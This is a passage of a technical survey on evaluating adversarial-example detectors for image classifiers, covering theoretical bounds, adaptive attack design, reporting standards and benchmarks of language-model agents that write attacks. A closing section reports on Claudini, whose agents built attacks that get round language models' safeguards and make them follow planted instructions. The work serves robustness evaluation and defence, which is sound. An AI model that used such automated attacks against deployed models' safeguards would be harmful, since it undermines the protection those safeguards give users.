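The theorem also counts an image as unsafe if a successful perturbation exists, however hard it is to find. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, cite earlier work that used digital signatures to build classifiers that resist every efficient attacker, for tasks on which no classifier can resist an unlimited one. The feasible set is then not empty, but no realistic attacker can find anything in it. Tramèr calls these tasks "unnatural", and nothing suggests that the image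 detectors in this literature have similar protection. Gluch and colleagues study a setting in which attackers and defenders have limited computation and inputs may be arbitrary, and they note that Tramèr's reduction does not apply there.

Finally, the check cannot produce an attack. If the search in step 2 returned a wrongly labelled image, that image would be a successful attack on the detector, but someone would still have to run the search.

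### When rejecting has a cost

The factor of two depends on treating every rejection of a perturbed image as a success, even when the change is tiny. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (Chen, Raghuram and colleagues, 2023) shows that this can be misleading. One detector for handwritten digits had 75.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4 and rejected under 2% of clean images. But for 99.3% of the images, some change of at most 0.02 caused a rejection. Ordinary camera noise might therefore make such a detector reject an image.

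They count a rejection as an error if the change is smaller than some fraction $\rho$ of the budget. Their detector rejects images within a distance $\delta\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. For two classes, they prove that it makes no more errors than the underlying classifier makes at a budget of

$$\max\{(\rho+\delta)\,\epsilon,\; (1-\delta)\,\epsilon\}$$

The first term ensures that small changes do not push an image into the rejected zone, and the second ensures that a full-sized attack cannot cross that zone. The best choice of $\delta$ makes the two terms equal, at $(1+\rho)\epsilon/2$. With $\rho = 0$, this gives Tramèr's factor of two. If a detector facing attacks of 8/255 must not reject changes below 2/255, the classifier has to be robust at 5/255 instead of 4/255. If the detector must not reject any change within the budget, the advantage disappears.

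Chen and colleagues also built a practical version, in which ten steps of PGD replace the exhaustive search for a differently labelled image nearby. To reject only about 5% of correctly labelled clean images, they had to limit the search to a radius of about 1.4/255. By their formula, the classifier must then be robust at 6.6/255, so the defence misses most of the possible advantage. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, counting a rejection as an error only if the image was clean, robust accuracy was about 57%, compared with 50% when the same classifiers rejected low-confidence images instead. Their attacks took the PGD step into account, so this small gain is more credible than most.

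Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Two Heads are Better than One*, apply Tramèr's construction to a learner that retrains on the incoming test images before labelling them. They prove that such a learner can need far fewer training examples than one that can reject inputs but not retrain on them, though it is not guaranteed to find a suitable model. In experiments, the method had 73.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which they take as a sign that their evaluation is reliable because it is below Tramèr's 79%.

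That is weak reassurance, because 79% was the best known result, not a theoretical limit. Tramèr's proof also assumes a fixed detector, whereas this one changes with the images it receives. The paper gives two figures for adversarial training with rejection but without retraining, 63.4% in one table and 45.8% in another, so the benefit of rejection alone is unclear. Palumbo and colleagues measured 44.8% for adversarial training with neither rejection nor retraining.

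None of these later papers disputes the 2022 proof.

### A guarantee from the margin

Some detectors come with a proof that covers every attack within the budget. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives one from the classifier's Lipschitz constant $L$, for which KoALA's theorem gave no value. If an image moves by an L2 distance of $\|\delta\|$, the list of class scores moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$.

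Let $q(x)$ be the lead of the predicted class over the runner-up. Suppose an attack changes the label of $x$ from "cat" to "dog". "Cat" led by at least $q(x)$ before the attack, and "dog" leads by at least $q(\hat{x})$ after it, so the difference between the two scores has changed by at least the sum of these leads. When a list of scores moves by a given L2 distance, the difference between two of them can change by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that distance. Therefore

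$$q(\hat{x}) + q(x) \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,L\,\|\delta\|$$

The defender does not know $q(x)$, but it is never negative, so a detector that rejects every image with a lead of at most $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$ catches every successful attack within the budget. With $L=1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.14. The attacker provably cannot get both a wrong label and a lead above this threshold.

The detector rejects many clean images. On a CIFAR-10 network built to have $L = 1$, it rejected 10.5% of them at an L2 budget of 0.1, 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1. Zhang and colleagues compare this with rejecting every image whose certified radius is below $\epsilon$, which rejected 59% of clean images at a budget of 0.3. Their formula gives the certified radius as $q/(\sqrt{2}L)$, which makes the two rules identical, so the difference probably comes from how the radius was computed rather than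 from a better test.

The detector also does not raise robust accuracy above what the classifier could certify without it. If a clean image passes the detector, its lead exceeds $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon$, so by the inequality no perturbation within the budget can change its label. The detector can therefore only help on images that it would reject even when clean, and Tramèr already counts those images as failures.

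Halving the threshold would recover the factor of two. A clean image that passes would have a lead above $\sqrt{2}L\epsilon/2$, so any successful attack on it would have a lead below that value. But some attacks on images with smaller leads could get through. Zhang and colleagues want to stop those too, because they consider a missed attack worse than a false alarm.

### Why the guarantee stops at standard networks

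For an ordinary pretrained network, the known upper bounds on $L$ are far too large to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate it near each input $z$. The defence runs a short attack of its own to find an image $z'$ within $\epsilon$ of $z$, and measures how much the lead of the original label falls. In the simpler of their two detectors, the estimate is

$$L' = \frac{q(z)-q(z')}{\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon}$$

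and the detector rejects $z$ if $q(z) + q(z') \le \sqrt{2}L'\epsilon$. Substituting the first formula into the second leaves $q(z') \le 0$. The Lipschitz estimate cancels out, and the detector simply rejects an image when the defender's own attack changes its label. This is Tramèr's reverse construction with a ten-step attack in place of an exhaustive search, and with the full budget instead of half.

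The proof covers an attacked image only if

$$L' \;\ge\; \frac{q(\hat{x})+q(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,\|\hat{x}-x\|}$$

The right-hand side depends on the clean image $x$, which the defender never sees. Researchers can check the condition in an experiment, but a deployed system cannot check whether the guarantee applies to a given image.

The attacker can influence the condition too. On a standard CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.1, the detector rejected every successful attack, along with 29.5% of clean images. The condition held for 76.4% of the attacks. When the attacks instead maximised the wrong class's lead, the detector still rejected all the successful ones, but only 9% met the condition. A slower estimate of $L'$ raised this to 98%. On ImageNet, the basic detector missed 12.6% of the images that the same attack had caused the network to mislabel. The defender's ten-step search is the obvious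 weak point, but Zhang and colleagues did not report an attack designed to make it fail.

The detector rejects far fewer clean inputs when the classifier is more robust. At a budget of 0.5, adversarial training reduced the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that the detector rejected from 92.7% to 29.8%, because the defender's attack succeeded on fewer of them.

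## How can one tell whether a claimed conflict is real?

Tramèr's reduction can show that a detector's claimed robustness is implausible, but only an attack can show that the claim is false. When an attack fails, the evaluator has to rule out a poor search as the cause before concluding that the attacker's objectives conflict.

A failed attack is stronger evidence that a defence is robust if the attack is good at breaking weak defences. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed defences are robust, and a weak attack breaks 20% of the other 90. Of the 82 unbroken defences, only about 12% are robust. If a better attack breaks 95% of the 90, about 69% of the unbroken defences are robust.

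### When the designers find an attack too difficult

*MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021) combines two detectors. One measures noise in the image to catch large perturbations. The other, ContraNet, is designed to catch small ones. It redraws the image from a compressed copy and the classifier's predicted label, then uses another network to check whether the result matches the original. The paper concludes that a successful adaptive attack is "rather difficult, if not impossible".

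Their main reason was that ContraNet receives only the classifier's final label. Picking the class with the highest score has no useful gradient, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient from ContraNet back through the classifier. But the attacker doesn't need to. The attacker can choose a target label $t$ in advance and minimise

$$L(x', t) + \lambda\, D\big(x',\, r(x', t)\big)$$

where $r(x',t)$ is the drawing for label $t$ and $D$ is the learned distance between the drawing and the image. With $t$ fixed, every part of this sum is a neural network with an ordinary gradient. Once the classifier outputs $t$, ContraNet uses the same label as the attacker did.

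Yang and colleagues also ruled out a gradient attack on the noise detector because the detector is "not trainable". Whether it can be trained is irrelevant, because the attacker changes the image. The noise score comes from a histogram, whose counts give no useful gradient, but an attacker could replace the counts with a smooth approximation.

Yang and colleagues attacked the network that redraws the image, rather than attacking the classifier and detectors together. They gave the network a stop sign with a wrong label, such as "speed limit 30 km/h", and used a one-step attack to try to make it draw a stop sign anyway. The network kept drawing the speed limit sign, even when they changed the compressed version of the image directly, which they called the "strongest possible adaptive attack".

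They judged these drawings by eye and did not report whether any passed the detector. An attacker only has to fool the network that compares the two pictures, which may accept a pair that looks different to a person. A one-step attack is also a poor way to search for such a pair. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the feasible set is empty.

Closed-loop control, another 2021 defence, adjusts a network's internal activations for each image so that they fit a simpler model of normal activity. Its designers wrongly thought adaptive attacks were infeasible, partly because they considered the gradient of the adjustment procedure too hard to compute. Croce and colleagues rebuilt the defence and measured 34.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 2/255, using images made to fool the network without these adjustments. When they attacked the full defence using BPDA,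 accuracy fell to 9.5%, and a better optimiser lowered it to 5.6%.

### Building a strong attack

Tramèr and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest attack on the whole defence and adding complications only when it fails. It is easier to find out why a simple attack failed, and all their successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' designers had tried.

Attacking the whole defence matters most when the defence processes the image before classifying it. One such defence compresses an image to remove changes to a few pixels. Its designers tested it on adversarial examples made for the classifier alone, and reported over 75% accuracy on handwritten digits when an attacker could change 55 pixels. Tramèr and colleagues ran a standard attack on the compression and the classifier together. The attack needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as for an undefended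 network.

A complicated defence may also depend mostly on one component. The generative classifier by Yingzhen Li and colleagues adds four terms to score each class, but three barely differ between classes. Tramèr and colleagues attacked only the fourth and cut accuracy below 5% on both digits and CIFAR-10. Although they did not try to evade the detector, it caught only 20% of the attacked digits and 10% of the CIFAR-10 images.

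Testing a claimed conflict requires an attack loss that is easy to optimise. One defence trains a network to place each image's features near a fixed point for its class, then picks the class whose point is nearest. One logit was near 0 and the others near −200, which made the usual cross-entropy loss hard to optimise. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack was 24%. Rescaling the logits reduced it to 18%, and moving the features directly towards the point for each wrong class reduced it to under 0.5%.

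The loss should also be consistent, meaning that a higher value always makes for a stronger attack. A weighted sum fails this test, because it can rise as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong label while the detector still rejects the image. Maximising the lower of two scores, as described earlier, gives a consistent alternative:

$$S(x') = \min\Big\{\max_{j \neq y} z_j(x') - z_y(x'),\;\; \varphi - g(x')\Big\}$$

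The first term is how far the highest-scoring wrong class is ahead of the true class, and the second is how far the detector's score is below its threshold. Apart from ties, the attack succeeds exactly when $S$ is positive. Multiplying either term by a positive constant can make the search easier without changing which images count as successes. $S$ can still be hard to maximise because its gradient comes from only one term at a time.

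Even with a good loss, the evaluator should try several optimisers. The k-Winners-Take-All defence keeps the $k$ largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the image alter which activations are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and its gradient is useful only over a very small distance. The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained version. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%, which showed that the defence had removed the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

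Defences that run an optimisation for each image need further checks. Croce and colleagues make six recommendations, most of which address mistakes they found in earlier evaluations:

1. Attack the static model and try the resulting images on the full defence. Include perturbations that failed against the static model, which AutoAttack discards by default.
2. Try attacks that use only the defence's scores or labels, and make sure they work. The designers of anti-adversary reported 86.0% accuracy under a label-only attack, with or without their defence. That was so close to the 88.0% accuracy on clean images that the attack had probably malfunctioned.
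3. Attack the full defence with its real gradients where possible. Yoon and colleagues had approximated the gradient of their purifier although they could have computed it exactly.
4. Where the real gradient is missing or vanishes, try several approximations. One option is to use the intermediate images that the defence produces.
5. If the defence is random, average over the randomness or fix the random seed.
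6. Design an attack for the particular defence, and check that it beats attacks that ignore the defence.

The last check would have exposed several weak evaluations. For example, the defence that blends each input with other images did about as well against its designers' adaptive attack as against an attack that ignored the blending, at least on an adversarially trained model. Tramèr and colleagues took this as a sign that the adaptive attack was badly designed.

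### Testing for the conflict itself

A strong attack measures how robust the whole system is, but the robustness may not come from a conflict. To find out, the evaluator can attack the demands separately and then together. For a detector with tests A and B, this takes four attacks: one that only causes a wrong label, one that also passes A, one that also passes B, and one that also passes both.

Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, the attacks produce a wrong label on 950, a wrong label that passes test A on 900, one that passes test B on 880, and one that passes both on 200. The attacker can then pass each test separately on at least 830 images, since $900 + 880 - 950 = 830$. On at least 630 of these, the attacks found no way to pass both tests at once. Only such images are evidence of a conflict between the tests. If the attack against test A alone had succeeded on just 210 images, test A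 would explain nearly all of the robustness.

Each attack has to be designed for the particular demands it is meant to meet. Yu and colleagues reported how often each of their three criteria caught an attack aimed at all three, which does not show how hard each criterion is to evade on its own.

The evaluator should then remove the perturbation budget. The attacker can now replace a picture of a cat with a clean picture of a truck that the detector accepts, so the feasible set cannot be empty, and any remaining failures must come from a flaw in the attack. This is how Tramèr and colleagues knew that something was wrong with the original evaluation of the speech detector that compares two transcripts. Its designers' attack sometimes failed even with no limit on distortion of the sound.

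An attack can pass this test and still be weak at a realistic budget. It is therefore worth reducing the budget in stages to check that the success rate never rises as the budget shrinks. In the evaluation of RADAR, it did rise. The check by Zimmermann and colleagues tests the attack at the realistic budget by planting a guaranteed adversarial example within it.

The trade-off itself needs more than a sweep of one weight. For each limit $s$ on the detector's score, the evaluator wants to know the largest lead that a wrong class can reach:

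$$m(s) = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon,\; g(x+\delta) \le s}\; \Big[\max_{j\neq y} z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)\Big]$$

The defence fails on an image if $m(\varphi)$ is positive. Any attack gives only a lower bound on $m(s)$, so the evaluator should run several methods, such as weighted sums, orthogonal steps and the loss $S$, and keep the best result at each limit.

Another useful test starts from the clean truck picture, which meets both demands but is far outside the budget. An attacker can move it towards the cat picture in small steps, undoing any step that restores the label "cat" or triggers the detector. The attack succeeds if the image gets within the budget of the cat picture. It needs only yes-or-no answers, so it avoids misleading gradients and the need to choose a weight. Earlier attacks offer other ways to look directly for an image that meets both demands, such as copying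 the features of the truck picture or searching the line between an original and an adversarial image.

Comparing the full defence with its static model, the classifier alone, helps to identify where any remaining robustness comes from. For example, Qian and colleagues reported 65.07% robust accuracy for a 2021 defence that changes the input. Croce and colleagues measured 12.6% for the full defence and 7.7% for its static model, so the defence added about five percentage points.

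Fixing the random seed shows how much of a defence's apparent resistance depends on chance. Attacks on the generative classifier for handwritten digits succeeded about 90% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues made the classifier's random sampling repeatable, without reducing its accuracy, their attacks succeeded every time.

### What to report

The main result should be worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correctly classified only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 to 600 out of 1,000, and another succeeds on images 401 to 1,000. Each attack alone leaves 40% accuracy, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every image.

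If a defence is randomised, the report must also say how many attempts the attacker gets. The generative classifier mislabelled some clean digits 5% to 10% of the time because its scores varied from run to run. At a 10% error rate, someone who submits the same unaltered image 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong label, if the errors are independent. To measure a perturbation's effect, the evaluator should choose the perturbation first and then test it on fresh random draws.

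Detection results should also be given at a low, stated false positive rate. Yang and colleagues instead reported accuracy on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. A detector that rejects 5% of clean images and 85% of attacked ones scores 90% on this measure, but so does one that rejects 20% of clean images and every attacked one, which would disrupt normal use far more. Their figures for the whole system counted every rejected attack as a success for the defence, so readers also need the share of attacked images that the system labelled correctly.

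The results should also include the defence's computing time. The nine defences that Croce and colleagues studied took between 2 and 518 times as long per image as their static models. A slow defence also takes longer to test. If a defence takes 407 times as long, an attack of 100 steps with 16 random runs per step takes at least as long as 650,000 ordinary predictions for each image. It is better to run a thorough attack on 100 images than a weak one on 10,000. With 100 images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most five percentage points, whereas a weak attack can overstate robustness by almost any amount.

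Designers should also publish code that others can run. For the benchmark *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) identified 211 suitable defence papers with public code but could reproduce only 46. Most of the others still did not work after a few hours of effort, often because of outdated software or missing instructions.

### Which baseline to beat

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, provides a baseline for defences that add something at test time. Croce and colleagues explain that it excludes models with zero gradients, randomised models and models that run an optimisation on each input, because standard attacks can be unreliable on them. These rules exclude many defences that claim to create a conflict, so the ranking mostly shows what training alone can achieve.

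A new defence should be compared with the leading model at the time of its evaluation, using the same dataset, norm and budget. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best adversarially trained model in the 2024 comparison by Fort and Lakshminarayanan had 73.7% robust accuracy. That figure should not be used as a reference for ImageNet, which has larger images and many more classes.

A defence can beat the static model without beating the best model. A detector that raises a weak classifier from 20% to 40% may have created a real conflict, but someone who wants a robust system would still do better with the 73.7% model. If the detector takes little compute, the obvious next experiment is to add it to that model.

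### Can AI systems build the attacks?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences they studied. A fixed set of attacks can still expose many poor evaluations. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised defences and, in all but one case, found lower robust accuracy than reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. But AutoAttack does not include a new loss designed around each defence's code.

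Agents based on language models can, at least in principle, test a claimed conflict by attacking the defence. In the AutoAdvExBench benchmark, an agent receives the code for a defence and must produce 1,000 adversarial images within a fixed budget. The benchmark contains 51 defence implementations from research projects and 24 from a course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An attack succeeds if it reduces accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean images.

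The final version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports these success rates:

| Attacker | Course exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

In an earlier version of the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the agents tested on research code, got 31 of the 51 defences to run in a usable form and made 22 differentiable. It built a working one-step attack on 13 and a successful PGD attack on 11. In one case, it replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the input pixels, which is useless for finding adversarial examples. Claude never found the right fix for a defence with misleading gradients. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, mainly because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

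These results already contradict the 2020 view for some defences, but the success rates are hard to interpret. A defence that falls from 90% to 44% counts as broken, even though it may still be fairly robust. The benchmark may also include defences that no attack can break by this definition, so the highest achievable score is unknown. Published attacks on some of the defences could have been in the models' training data, though giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much. Language models have improved considerably since those tests, so 37% probably understates what agents can do now.

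More recent evidence comes from attacks on language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents that repeatedly wrote and tested attack code found white-box attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods at getting round models' safeguards or making models follow planted instructions. *Claudini* argues that any credible defence should at least withstand attacks designed by such agents. The same approach suits image classifiers, because a program can measure each attack's success and the agent can use the result to improve the next attempt.

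If designers claim that their defence creates a conflict, the agent should also have to run the tests for one. The agents in the earlier AutoAdvExBench study followed a fixed sequence that ended with PGD and did not include attacking two demands separately or searching for images that met both. Their attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so designers can afford to try many different attacks before they publish.
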